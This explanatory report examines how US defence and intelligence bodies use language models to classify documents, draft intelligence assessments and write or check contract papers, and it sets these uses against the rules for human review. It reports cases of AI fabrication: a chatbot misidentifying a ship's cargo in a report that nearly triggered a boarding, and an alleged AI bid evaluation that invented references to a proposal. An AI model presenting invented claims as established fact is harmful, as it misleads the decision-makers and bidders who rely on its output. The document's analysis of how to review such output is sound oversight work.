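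Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and underclassification, and that most information is probably not so sensitive that a mistake would matter much. But he worried that software could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that nobody would catch an error before the department shared the document with an ally whose networks are less secure. Faster declassification could also make compilation a bigger problem, because an adversary would have more individually harmless pieces of information to combine. Wallin also questioned the short timetable.

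The Air Force briefed the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President, on ACME, and the board discussed the system again on 10 November. The board's published summary, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), does not give its conclusions. Two weeks later, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that officials want to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

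To judge the pilot, the department would need to count markings that are too low separately from those that are too high, and to test ACME on new, unmarked drafts. It would also need to test ACME on whole documents made from unclassified parts, since a system that marks each paragraph correctly could still miss that the paragraphs together reveal the date when 300 soldiers leave.

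## Intelligence reports: analytic standards and machine-written drafts

Of the four barracks documents, only the Secret assessment has to meet written standards for the quality of its reasoning. If the Army releases it as finished intelligence, the same tradecraft rules apply as for an assessment of a foreign missile programme. These rules predate today's chatbots and cover uncertainty, assumptions and alternative explanations, which the military and civilian guidance on model drafts barely mentions.

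The rules are strict partly because readers can seldom check a report's claims themselves. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles the way a member of Congress who doubts a letter about a barracks can visit the building. *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an agency to observe the world and make sense of it for them. An analyst who asks a model what a stack of reports means delegates part of that work again, this time to the model. The agency's reviewers are then probably the last people who can compare the model's answer with the evidence.

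### What Directive 203 demands

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, dates from 2007, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence rewrote it in 2015. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine tradecraft standards. A language model can help with all nine standards but can meet few of them without a person.

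| Tradecraft standard | What a model draft can do | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Repeat descriptions from the reports it received | Read the collector's comments on each important source |
| Explain uncertainty | Use the approved words | Ask what evidence supports each word |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Label sentences, with some mistakes | Trace every stated fact to a report |
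| Analyse alternatives | List many quickly | Add missing ones and test the serious ones |
| Address the reader's needs and the implications | Do so if the request describes the reader | Judge this from knowledge of the decision ahead |
| Argue clearly and logically | Write clearly; the logic varies | Test each step of the argument |
| Explain changes from earlier judgements | Do so if it has the earlier assessments | Compare the draft with the last published judgement |
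| Make accurate judgements | Sometimes | Check the facts now and score the judgements later |
| Use effective visuals | Draw charts and maps | Compare them with the data |

The standard on uncertainty defines its terms as probability ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. If the model writes that a foreign service is "likely" to learn of the soldiers' move from public notices, the reviewer cannot check that word as they would check a date. Whether or not the service finds out, the outcome would not prove "likely" wrong.

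An agency can check probability words such as "likely" only in bulk. If it collects 100 events that its drafts called "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should happen. Agencies already have to evaluate their analytic products against Directive 203, so they could grade model drafts separately in the same way. An analyst with a single draft has to examine the reasons given for the judgement instead. Running the same request five times is a quick extra test. If the answers range from "unlikely" to "very likely", the word in the draft means little. Five identical answers are only limited evidence that the word is right, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

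Directive 203 also separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst may not combine the two in one sentence, and software can easily catch violations. Confidence levels in a model draft are a harder problem, because "we assess with high confidence" describes an opinion that people hold, and nobody holds it until an analyst has read the evidence and agrees. A reviewer should therefore delete every confidence level from a model draft and put back only those that an analyst can defend.

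Reviewers need to read most closely when separating evidence from judgement. Suppose a draft states that "families are leaving the base in June", but the only source is a newsletter announcing a farewell picnic. The departure is then a judgement, and the argument also rests on an unstated assumption that foreign services read base newsletters. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state it openly and explain what would change if it were wrong. Models often drop "the source believes that" and leave a plain statement of fact, which usually reads better. The reviewer has to decide whether each sentence is reported information, an assumption or a judgement.

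Analysis must use all available sources, but a model with a search tool finds only what is in its library and open to the user's account. If the most important report is in a restricted compartment that the user cannot open, the draft will omit it with no sign of a gap. ODNI's Directive 505 tells agencies to design and deploy their AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206, and links this to giving the AI suitable access to data. A reviewer still needs to know which collections the model searched, and someone with wider access may have to read the draft.

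### Endnotes, sources and the 2024 standard

Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how analysts identify their sources. Analysts must provide endnotes for the significant reporting on which their judgements depend. They also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives and possible bias. They can include a summary statement on how strong the sources are as a whole and which matter most.

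Invented references should be the easiest fault to catch, because intelligence reports carry serial numbers that a reviewer on the right network can look up in a minute. Errors in describing a source's quality are harder to catch. A report from a human source may include a warning that the informant heard the claim from a cousin, or wants a visa. If the model leaves the warning out, the claim looks much stronger than it is, even though the endnote is still correct.

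Repeated reporting causes a similar problem. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, for the false claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. A language model that receives three reports from the same informant may describe the claim as confirmed by three reports. People have made this mistake too, but an analyst who works on a subject for years tends to recognise an informant's story. The reviewer has to trace the reports to their origins and count the original sources rather than the endnotes.

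In December 2024 the intelligence community issued Standard 206-01, which covers how to cite publicly available information, commercially available information, open-source intelligence and generative AI. Citing generative AI lets readers see that some of the content came from a model, which is better than leaving them to assume that an analyst found it.

Citing a language model does not turn its answer into evidence. A second person can read a newspaper article cited in an endnote, but a chatbot may not give the same answer again. DeLaCerda proposes that Air Force writers find an outside source for a factual claim or leave it out, and this rule would work for intelligence reports too. Citing the model makes more sense for work it did, such as translating a speech or sorting 2,000 news articles by topic, because the reviewer can check a sample of that work.

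### A report that nearly sent troops onto a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, which one source called "entirely false", and found that an analyst had written it with AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

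Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

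The story rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command had not commented when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Still, the two uses of AI it describes are ordinary, and the second may have done as much harm as the first. Decision-makers are used to trusting that format because someone has normally weighed the contents before they see it.

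The standards in Directives 203 and 206 would have helped only if someone had applied them. An endnote would have led a reviewer to the line in the manifest. The next step, from the item on the manifest to a nuclear programme, was a judgement and needed alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ship in 1,000 on a route carries nuclear parts. A certain kind of pump appears on the manifests of 90% of those ships and 2% of the others. The chance that a ship with the pump on its manifest is carrying nuclear parts is then

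(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

Directive 203 uses the word "remote" for a 4% probability. A 4% chance that the ship is carrying nuclear components may justify asking more questions about it, but a commander has no reason to ask them if the draft simply states that the components are on board.

Review also caught the error in this close call, though very late. Officials found it once they examined the report, so anyone who had looked earlier could apparently have found it too. If someone did review the report before it circulated, that person missed both the false identification and the need to ask where it came from.

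### Staff accountability and notice under Directive 505

Under the sixth policy section of Directive 505, intelligence staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its recommendations and findings when appropriate.

The wording gives staff a power but no explicit duty to use it. An analyst who never rejects anything still complies with it, as long as the agency would have allowed a rejection. The duty to check comes from Directives 203 and 206, which apply to analytic products however they are written. The power still matters because it puts some obligations on the agency. An analyst cannot realistically challenge a finding without access to the reports behind it, or replace one without the time and skill to do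 the analysis. If a branch chief allows only ten minutes for each draft, the analyst has little chance of finding a reason to reject it.

ODNI also requires agencies to tell users how to report problems with a tool's performance, and to have a process for deciding who is responsible for unexpected or inaccurate results. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and have a procedure for reporting misuse that allows anonymous complaints where appropriate. Records from these processes could show an agency which tools' drafts reviewers correct most often.

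The directive requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when they receive intelligence data that AI "produced or substantially influenced", unless operational needs, security, or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. It does not define "substantially", so an agency has to decide whether to tell the reader when a model suggested five explanations and the analyst wrote up one of them by hand.

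The exceptions are understandable, since a notice might reveal that an agency can process a certain kind of intercept by machine. But they also mean that the absence of a notice does not prove that people did the work. The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently learned of the AI only when they looked into the report. It is unclear whether Directive 505 covered the report, because the analyst worked for a military command and nobody has publicly identified the chatbot.

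Another gap is that Directive 505 mostly does not apply to AI that anyone can use for free, if the agency has not modified it, uses it on the same terms as the public and follows other laws and policies. An analyst who lawfully asks a free chatbot for background on a foreign election therefore has no duty under the directive to tell readers about it. Standard 206-01 partly fills this gap if the analyst cites the tool.

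### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), rescinded the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. It neither requires a person to review what a model writes nor reserves analytic judgement for people. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that competitors use AI with little regard for such oversight.

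The memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" and makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, but not the accuracy of reports. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and agencies to test and verify them. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A reviewer who corrects a draft arguably does this, but the definition would also fit an engineer who watches error rates and never reads a report.

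The memorandum's provision on training is the most relevant to reviewers. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary 120 days, until early October, to develop a curriculum that covers the capabilities and limitations of current AI. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may deal with analysis in more detail.

Directive 505 probably remains in force despite the repeal of NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". ODNI issued the directive under the National Security Act, a 2022 intelligence law and Executive Order 12333, and the memorandum changes none of these. The memorandum also tells the heads of intelligence agencies to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed. However, ODNI wrote that the directive advanced NSM-25's goals, so one could argue that it was part of the repealed guidance.

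The repeal leaves Directive 505's section on people intact because that section does not mention NSM-25. Staff accountability, the power to reject findings and the notice to recipients all stand until ODNI changes them. The only part of the directive that applied to free public chatbots was the clause on the risk framework, and the President has now withdrawn the minimum practices that clause incorporated. The intelligence community's chief AI officer could independently add restrictions to the framework, and any such additions may survive.

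A successor to Directive 505 could keep the section on people almost word for word without conflicting with the memorandum, but the public text does not require ODNI to keep it. The memorandum's main instruction is to speed up adoption, and an official looking for "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" might well count a watermark as one.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He was speaking in Washington at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group that works on technology and national security.

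Other accounts went further. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) reposted a news story that called it the agency's first "autonomous" report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) first said that nobody was involved in the writing, but later said only that the report "may be" the first of that kind. None of these accounts quotes Ellis directly on the report. "Generated by AI" could equally mean that a model picked the raw material and wrote every word, or that an officer chose the sources, wrote the request and corrected the result.

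It is also unclear what kind of report it was. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), by someone who attended the speech, called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs the CIA's human sources. The directorate's reports usually pass on what a source said, and analysts elsewhere decide what it means. If the attendee was right, the model may have turned an officer's notes into a standard report, which is a much smaller step than writing finished intelligence. A reviewer of such a report would mainly check that it matches the notes and keeps the warnings about the source. Directive 203's standards on alternatives and judgements would hardly apply.

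Machine drafting in US intelligence began before the first report. Fortune (2024) described a 2019 operation, Sable Spear, in which a contractor used generative AI to give US agencies summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases.

Ellis said the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within about two years. This AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", Ellis said, but it would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgements are the few conclusions at the front of an assessment, and often the only part a busy official reads. It is hard to draft them without doing some of the thinking, because drafting means choosing which conclusion comes first and how firmly to state it.

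Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner", but promised that people would make the key decisions. In June the CIA's director said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026) that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and would not wait for a risk-free approach. He also said that good intelligence requires good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". Neither official explained who would sign an AI coworker's draft or what that person would have to read first. Under either statement, an analyst who approves 30 machine-written judgements in a morning could still count as the person making the decisions.

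Software could help check drafts against the mechanical tradecraft standards, for example by flagging a missing endnote or a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood. Other standards leave more room for dispute. In February, the CIA (2026) announced in *DCIA Retracts Biased Intelligence Products to Reinforce CIA Analytic Objectivity* that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 intelligence products from the past decade to be retracted or substantially revised because they fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence. A presidential advisory board had selected the 19 from hundreds, and an internal review under Ellis agreed. Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) examined one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and argued that its analysis was strong and that the retractions were themselves political.

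All those products had been through the CIA's release process, and qualified people still disagreed about whether they met the standards. A model trained on one side's judgments of which products were sound would apply the same judgments to every draft, and analysts might take its assessments as neutral. An agency that uses such a tool should let analysts see why it flagged each problem and overrule it on the record.

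### Convincing drafts and extra hypotheses

In June 2026 the CIA's journal published a warning that machine-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A model can also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which an analyst under time pressure may accept uncritically. The warning extends to junior analysts, who learn to judge evidence partly by arguing over drafts with their seniors and may do less of this if a model supplies the draft. They may also settle on the most common interpretation of events, although Directive 203 requires them to consider others.

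Defense One (2026) quoted a concern that AI tools can discourage even experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. It also reported experiments in which people relied on a model's answers. Many other studies have examined this reliance.

Analysts gave alternative explanations too little attention long before chatbots existed. Considering them takes time, and a team that already has a favourite explanation tends to do it last and briefly. The case for the tools starts with their potential to help with this. Ellis included testing conclusions among the coworkers' tasks. A model can propose ten explanations in under a minute and, unlike an analyst, does not risk its career by contradicting the branch chief.

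A common way to test explanations is to draw a table with hypotheses across the top and reports down the side. The analyst marks whether each report fits each hypothesis. Reports that fit every hypothesis don't help the analyst choose between them, however many there are, so the analyst looks for reports that count against one hypothesis but not another. Four hypotheses and 25 reports make 100 boxes. If each box took three minutes, the table would take five hours to fill. Analysts often skip this method because it takes so long.

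If a model fills the table, the analyst can concentrate on the reports that separate the hypotheses. If there are ten of these, checking their 40 boxes against the original text takes two hours. The saving depends on the model's marks, and a wrong mark could make a decisive report look irrelevant, so the analyst should also check a sample of the other 60. Four more hypotheses would double the size of the table but might add little if they are all versions of the same idea.

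The warning and the case for the tools are both plausible, but neither rests on test results. An agency could test them by giving similar teams the same reports, letting only some use a model, and counting how often each team considered the explanation that later proved right. The number of alternatives in the finished text would be a poor measure, because a model can easily list possibilities that nobody took seriously.

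Until an agency runs such a test, it could get some protection by having the Army analyst read the main reports and write down a first judgement and the likely alternatives before opening the model's draft. The draft might then include something the analyst had missed, such as the possibility that a foreign service could learn more from the contractor's job advertisements than from the base newsletter. The analyst would have to find those advertisements before putting the idea in the assessment. A reviewer who received the analyst's first list and the model's suggestions could see which ideas came from the model and what evidence the analyst had found for them. Writing the first list might take half an hour, and an analyst who cannot do it probably does not know the subject well enough to review the draft.

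## Acquisition documents: the rules and the trials in contracting offices

An analyst who writes down a first judgement before opening a model's draft can compare the two. Some US contracting staff have tried going further, with people writing the whole document and a model checking it, while others let the model write the first draft.

Mistakes in contract documents can be expensive, partly because competitors look for them. A company that loses a competition can formally challenge the award by filing a bid protest, often with GAO. Protests are so common that programme managers often allow three months for one in their schedules, according to Breaking Defense's *Trust but verif-AI*.

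### What a model can write and what an official must decide

If the barracks contractor will finish the rooms but not the roof, the base needs a new contract for the roof. The contracting office might start with a request for information, in which it asks companies what they could offer without committing to buy. The office then writes requirements that describe the work and an acquisition plan that explains how it will buy that work. Next, it invites bids through a request for proposals, which lists the evaluation factors, such as price and experience, that officials will use to compare them. To buy from one company without a competition, the office has to write a justification. It keeps these papers in the contract file, along with the reasons for choosing the winner.

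A model can draft or check any of these documents, but some errors do more harm than others. A vague question in a request for information wastes an afternoon at a few companies. An evaluation factor that requires ten years' experience with a roofing material sold for only six years would exclude every bidder who answered truthfully.

The law reserves certain decisions for officials but mostly does not specify who or what writes the first draft. Federal procurement rules have long listed "inherently governmental" functions that an agency may not hand to a contractor. In contracting, these include deciding what to buy, approving requirements and evaluation criteria, voting on the board that evaluates bids, and awarding or ending a contract. The official who picks the winner may use other people's analysis but must exercise independent judgement.

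That list concerns contractors, not software. Haroun (2026), in *Augmented Acquisition*, sets a similar limit for AI, because a contracting officer's legal authority to commit public money cannot pass to a machine. But lawyers point out in Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* that even if officials make every final decision, a model may still supply the basis for those decisions, and that bidders cannot easily tell whether it was biased or invented something.

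Contracting officers also have to distinguish the rules for buying AI from the rules for using it. OMB's memo M-25-22 covers buying AI, including matters such as data rights and dependence on one supplier. M-25-21 and the Army's instruction to "distrust and verify" apply when an officer uses AI to buy something else, for example by asking ChatGPT Mil to write a scope of work for a roof.

Bid evaluation could count as high-impact under M-25-21. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, argued that few civilian agencies report it that way, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). In his view, the others either have not adopted the required safeguards or have not disclosed them.

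### The Army's 2024 decision

In 2024 the Army decided to let language models draft acquisition documents. It used Ask Sage, a commercial service that offers more than 150 AI models, on the Army's secure cloud. The company's list of tasks included writing requests for information, requests for proposals and scopes of work, and "down-selecting bidders". Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, described the safeguards to Breaking Defense.

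Before the software drafts a request for proposals, the user must answer questions about the type of contract, the scope of the work and how to narrow the field to a winner. A model writes the draft, and a second model assesses it for legal risks and for compliance with the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defence supplement. For some functions, conventional software with fixed rules double-checks the models. The user then receives a list of passages that may be unclear and reviews the document. The Army said that "all contracts will still go through our legal process".

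The opening questions are probably the best of these safeguards. They make a person choose before there is any fluent text to agree with, and if the office saves the answers, it can later see who chose what. But they do not correct a bad choice. If the officer picks the wrong type of contract, the whole draft will be written for that type and will look consistent.

The second model is well suited to finding missing clauses because it can compare a draft with the text of a regulation, but it cannot determine whether the barracks needs a new roof or a patch. It may also make the same mistakes as the first model, as different models did on the puzzles used by Kelly and colleagues.

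Chaillan expected the user to read everything, but Breaking Defense compared this with the way people click "Okay" on privacy policies. The list of unclear passages could make the problem worse, because someone who receives five doubtful passages will probably read those closely and skim the rest, where any errors the software did not flag will be. Chaillan also claimed that the software understands procurement rules better than people do, since ten people would give ten different answers about them. Even if they would, that does not show that the software's answer is right.

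In December 2024 the Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace, a general writing and analysis service built on Ask Sage's software. By 2026 the Army was facing a lawsuit over AI in bid evaluation, a later stage of contracting.

### A disputed evaluation at White Sands

In late July 2026 TRAX International Corporation sued over the Army's award of roughly $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Washington Technology, TRAX alleges that the Army used AI to evaluate the bids, that the AI made up references to TRAX's proposal, and that nobody on the evaluation board checked them. The Army declined to comment on the case but has conceded that the record does not support one of the weaknesses it assigned to TRAX.

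GAO had already denied the company's protest on 14 May, in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). It considered the unsupported weakness a "harmless error", according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. The winning bid cost $29.4 million more, so TRAX argues that removing the weakness could have changed the result. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

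The concession shows that a false statement got through the evaluation, but not whether a tool wrote it, since a tired evaluator can also attribute a sentence to the wrong bid. TRAX complains that it cannot tell from the records given to GAO whether a person or a tool wrote the winner's strengths. If that is right, the Army may have as much trouble disproving the allegation as TRAX has proving it. An evaluation board could avoid this by recording who wrote each strength and weakness and which page of the bid it relies on, so that a second evaluator could check it.

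Another bidder, Salient CRGT, made a similar allegation against a Defense Department agency, and in January 2026 GAO dismissed it as abandoned. Burr & Forman suggests that the company lacked the information to support the allegation, and advises bidders to ask at their debriefings how the agency used generative AI.

### Three projects that used models as checkers

The trials presented at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium in 2025 and 2026 mostly used models to check existing documents for faults. *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages* (Nangia and Wardwell, 2025) deals with the Navy's contracting papers. *Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance* (Robert, Olea and Hindka, 2025) compares software documents with safety standards. Haroun described a system at Incirlik Air Base in Türkiye.

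| Project | Who built and evaluated it | Task | Sample | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nangia and Wardwell, comments | Navy procurement staff and the company Avum | Find faults in justifications and acquisition plans | Three justifications, with counts for two | Model matched 10 of 12 reviewers' comments |
| Nangia and Wardwell, grades | The same team | Grade a plan against each requirement | Results shown for one plan | Grades and certainty scores, with no count of wrong grades |
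| Robert and colleagues | Software Engineering Institute and university researchers | Find gaps and contradictions | More than 100 test statements | Early impressions, with no detection rate |
| Haroun | Eudia, the company that makes the system | Check documents that people wrote | About five months at one squadron; number of documents not given | Estimated cuts in contracting time of 31% to 43% |

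### The Navy's reviews

Procurement staff compare each justification or acquisition plan with a template in the Navy's rules before a senior Navy official signs it. The staff found this repetitive and asked whether a language model could do it. The team used NIPRGPT, an experimental government platform, and counted how many of the formal reviewers' comments the model also made. The model made four of the reviewers' five comments on a justification for work by the company Draper, and six of seven on one for modernising the destroyer USS Pinckney.

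That is encouraging for a first look, but 12 comments are very few. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Agreement rose from 80% on the first document to 86% on the second, the Pinckney justification, and Nangia and Wardwell concluded that the model had learned from the reviewers' feedback. One fewer match on the second document would have turned that rise into a fall, to 71%. *A Bold New Future*, the slides by Nangia, Wardwell and Mora on the same project, puts the agreement at "over 85%", but the published counts come to 83%.

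The team also loaded reviewers' annotated documents into the library that the model searched. The team does not say whether it kept the comments on a test document out of that library. If it did not, the model could easily match the reviewers' comments by looking them up. For the Draper justification, the file listed as the first submission has the same name as the final clean copy. This may be only a clerical error, but it leaves some doubt about which version the model read.

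Agreement with reviewers is also an incomplete measure, because it does not count false alarms or faults that both the model and the reviewers missed. A model that objected to every paragraph would match all 12 comments but be useless. Nangia and colleagues say the model found further problems that people had not flagged, but they do not report how many it found or how many were real.

A test on contract clauses showed why false alarms matter. The team gave NIPRGPT data files from awarded contracts and asked it which clauses were missing. The files omit clauses that appear only in attachments, so the model could not determine whether a clause was absent from the contract itself. For a contract that pays the company's costs plus a fixed fee, it suggested a changes clause meant for fixed-price contracts, "or the appropriate" alternative. A contract specialist would recognise the problem at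 once, but a new employee might paste the clause in.

### Low confidence as a warning

The same team built a second tool with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model. It gives an acquisition plan a grade of A, B, C, D or F on each requirement, along with a certainty score, and flags low scores for a person to check. If pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to each grade, the score is

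certainty = exp(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The score is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one grade and 0.2 when it gives all five the same probability. If it gives B 90% and C 10%, the score is about 0.72.

This measures how uncertain the model is between grades. A model that has misread a requirement may still be certain of its grade. Nangia and Wardwell suggest that reviewers concentrate on low grades instead of rereading sections that the model confidently graded A or B. The most dangerous mistake is then a confident A for a section that deserves an F, because reviewers are unlikely to reread it.

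The certainty score could still be useful if the model's grades tend to be wrong more often when its certainty is low. To test this, the team would need experts to grade a few hundred of the same requirements without seeing the model's answers, then compare the model's error rates at high and low certainty. The published results do not include this comparison. Until someone makes it, a reviewer can reasonably check sections with low certainty scores more closely, but cannot reasonably skip a section because its score is high.

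### Gaps and contradictions in software documents

The Software Engineering Institute is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works closely with the Defense Department. Its researchers wanted to find three kinds of fault:

- incompleteness, as when a safety policy requires an analysis of "safety-critical signals" and the document only analyses "signals";
- inconsistency, as when one document uses "resiliency" for protection from hackers and another uses it for recovery from faults;
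- discrepancy, as when the requirements allow 5 milliseconds for a task and the design allows 50.

They wrote more than 100 statements, most of them without any fault, and had ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and models running on their own computers compare them with military and NASA safety standards. The faultless statements are a strength of the design because they can show how often a model reports a problem that isn't there, which the Navy's count of matched comments could not.

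But Robert and colleagues reported only early impressions. Some models caught subtle mismatches in units or thresholds, while others struggled unless the contradiction was obvious. When the request did not define the three kinds of fault, answers varied so much that users had to read them several times. The models are also old now, and those of late 2026 would probably do better on the same statements.

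The researchers would rather have a model miss a minor fault than invent one that sends a team on a pointless search. That preference makes sense when other people will review the document anyway, but it is wrong for a last check before signature, where a missed fault in a safety document could hurt someone and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. An office therefore has to decide what the check is for before setting how sensitive the model should be.

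Even a perfect comparison of documents would not show whether what was delivered matches them. Acquisition staff told the researchers that documents often agree with each other while the software does something different. A contracting officer has the same problem with the roof, which may leak even when every document about it is in order.

### The system at Incirlik

At Incirlik, the model checks what people write. Eudia, a Silicon Valley company, developed the system under an Air Force research contract with the 39th Contracting Squadron. As an officer drafts a justification or pricing memo, the software compares the text with federal and Air Force rules, local policy and past contracts. It marks possible faults, cites the rule and explains the risk in plain language. The officer can accept, change or reject each suggestion. In one example, a justification mentioned market research without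 giving the report or its date. In another, a report named three possible suppliers without explaining why the office had ruled out two of them.

Officers told Eudia that they felt more confident defending their work. Haroun, the company's chief executive, also reports fewer errors in several kinds of document, but does not publish before-and-after error counts.

Eudia estimates the time savings at 31% for simple purchases and 43% for complex competitions, and gives two different figures, 31% and 34%, for the average at a typical squadron. The published baseline comes from a different organisation, the Air Force Test Center, and consists of target times rather than measured ones. Against its targets of 30 and 240 days, the savings would be about 9 days on a simple purchase and 103 on a competition. A competition takes months partly because companies need time to write bids and officials need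 time to read them, so a document checker would have to prevent a lot of rework to save 103 days.

A developer's own pilot can still show that the software runs on an approved network, that it handles real documents, and that busy officers are willing to use it. It can also reveal practical obstacles, such as the clauses missing from the Navy's data files. But it is poor evidence of how many faults the software misses, because the developer usually learns only about the ones that somebody found. The developer also picks the examples and has a product to sell or a project to defend.

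An outside team could run a better trial fairly simply by planting known faults in copies of old contract files, assigning the files at random to officers with and without the software, and counting the faults that remain, the false alarms and the hours spent.

### Which order leaves less to miss

Suppose the office wants to award the roof work to the barracks contractor without a competition, and a model drafts a justification containing 40 checkable claims. At the invented rates used earlier, 2% of the claims are wrong and the officer catches 80% of the errors. The draft would then contain 0.8 errors on average, and 0.16 would remain after the officer's review.

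In the reverse order, the officer writes and the model checks. Suppose the officer gets 4% of the claims wrong, the model flags 80% of those errors, and the officer responds correctly to 90% of the valid flags. The draft then starts with 1.6 errors, and about 0.45 remain after the check. This order leaves fewer errors than the first only if the officer gets fewer than about 1.4% of claims wrong. On these numbers alone, having a person write first is not obviously safer.

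The remaining errors differ, though, depending on who writes the draft. A model drafting the justification may write that only this contractor has the building's drawings, because justifications often contain such a reason. The officer then has to notice that the claim, though plausible, has no support in the file. An officer who writes the justification usually knows whether the engineers made that claim. That officer is more likely to forget a date, cite an old edition or leave out a clause, and a model given the rules is fairly good at finding those mistakes. It is also easier to judge a flagged sentence with a citation beside it than to search 40 unmarked sentences for errors.

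Using the model as a checker can also cause mistakes. Officers may take the absence of a flag as clearance, even for facts the model cannot check. False alarms also tire officers. If the model raises 15 on this justification, the officer sees about 16 flags, only about one of them correct, and may start dismissing them all by the third document. If the software replaces a colleague's review, only the writer reads the justification closely.

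Contracting staff also told Haroun that an officer who did not write a justification may be unable to explain it to an auditor or in a protest, and may gradually lose the skill to write one. This objection to model drafts supports the case for Eudia's product, but it is sensible because the law requires the official's own judgement. A person who writes everything, though, saves no drafting time, and saving time is the main reason many offices want a model.

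The order of drafting and checking can vary with the document. A model could draft the request for information, where a mistake does little harm, from the officer's answers to fixed questions. For the justification and the evaluation of bids, the officer should write the reasons first, have the model check for missing clauses and dates, and then give the result to a colleague. If that colleague catches 80% of the remaining errors, independently of the earlier checks, the average number of errors falls from 0.45 to 0.09.

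### Documents that arrive from outside

Contracting offices also receive documents that outsiders may have written or altered with a language model. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between companies and civilian agencies, penalised the construction management company Venergy for falsified financial records. The board found that the company may have used the chatbot Grok to alter them, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026).

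The Department of Veterans Affairs had ended a contract with Venergy, which demanded about $4.23 million for delays. During the case, Venergy handed over audited financial statements that the department's expert on construction damages could not reconcile with information the department already had. White boxes on the statements for 2020, 2022 and 2023 covered schedules of the company's contracts and its earnings from them. The board concluded that if nobody had noticed, the department would have had to defend itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

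There is little evidence that AI was involved. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who helped produce the documents was a proponent of Grok and had access to the executive's Adobe Acrobat account. The executive did not know whether that person had altered anything, and the company had not asked. Putting a white box on a page requires only ordinary editing software. The board sanctioned Venergy by dismissing the $4.23 million claim, but did not dismiss Venergy's appeal against the termination or the government's $1.84 million claim.

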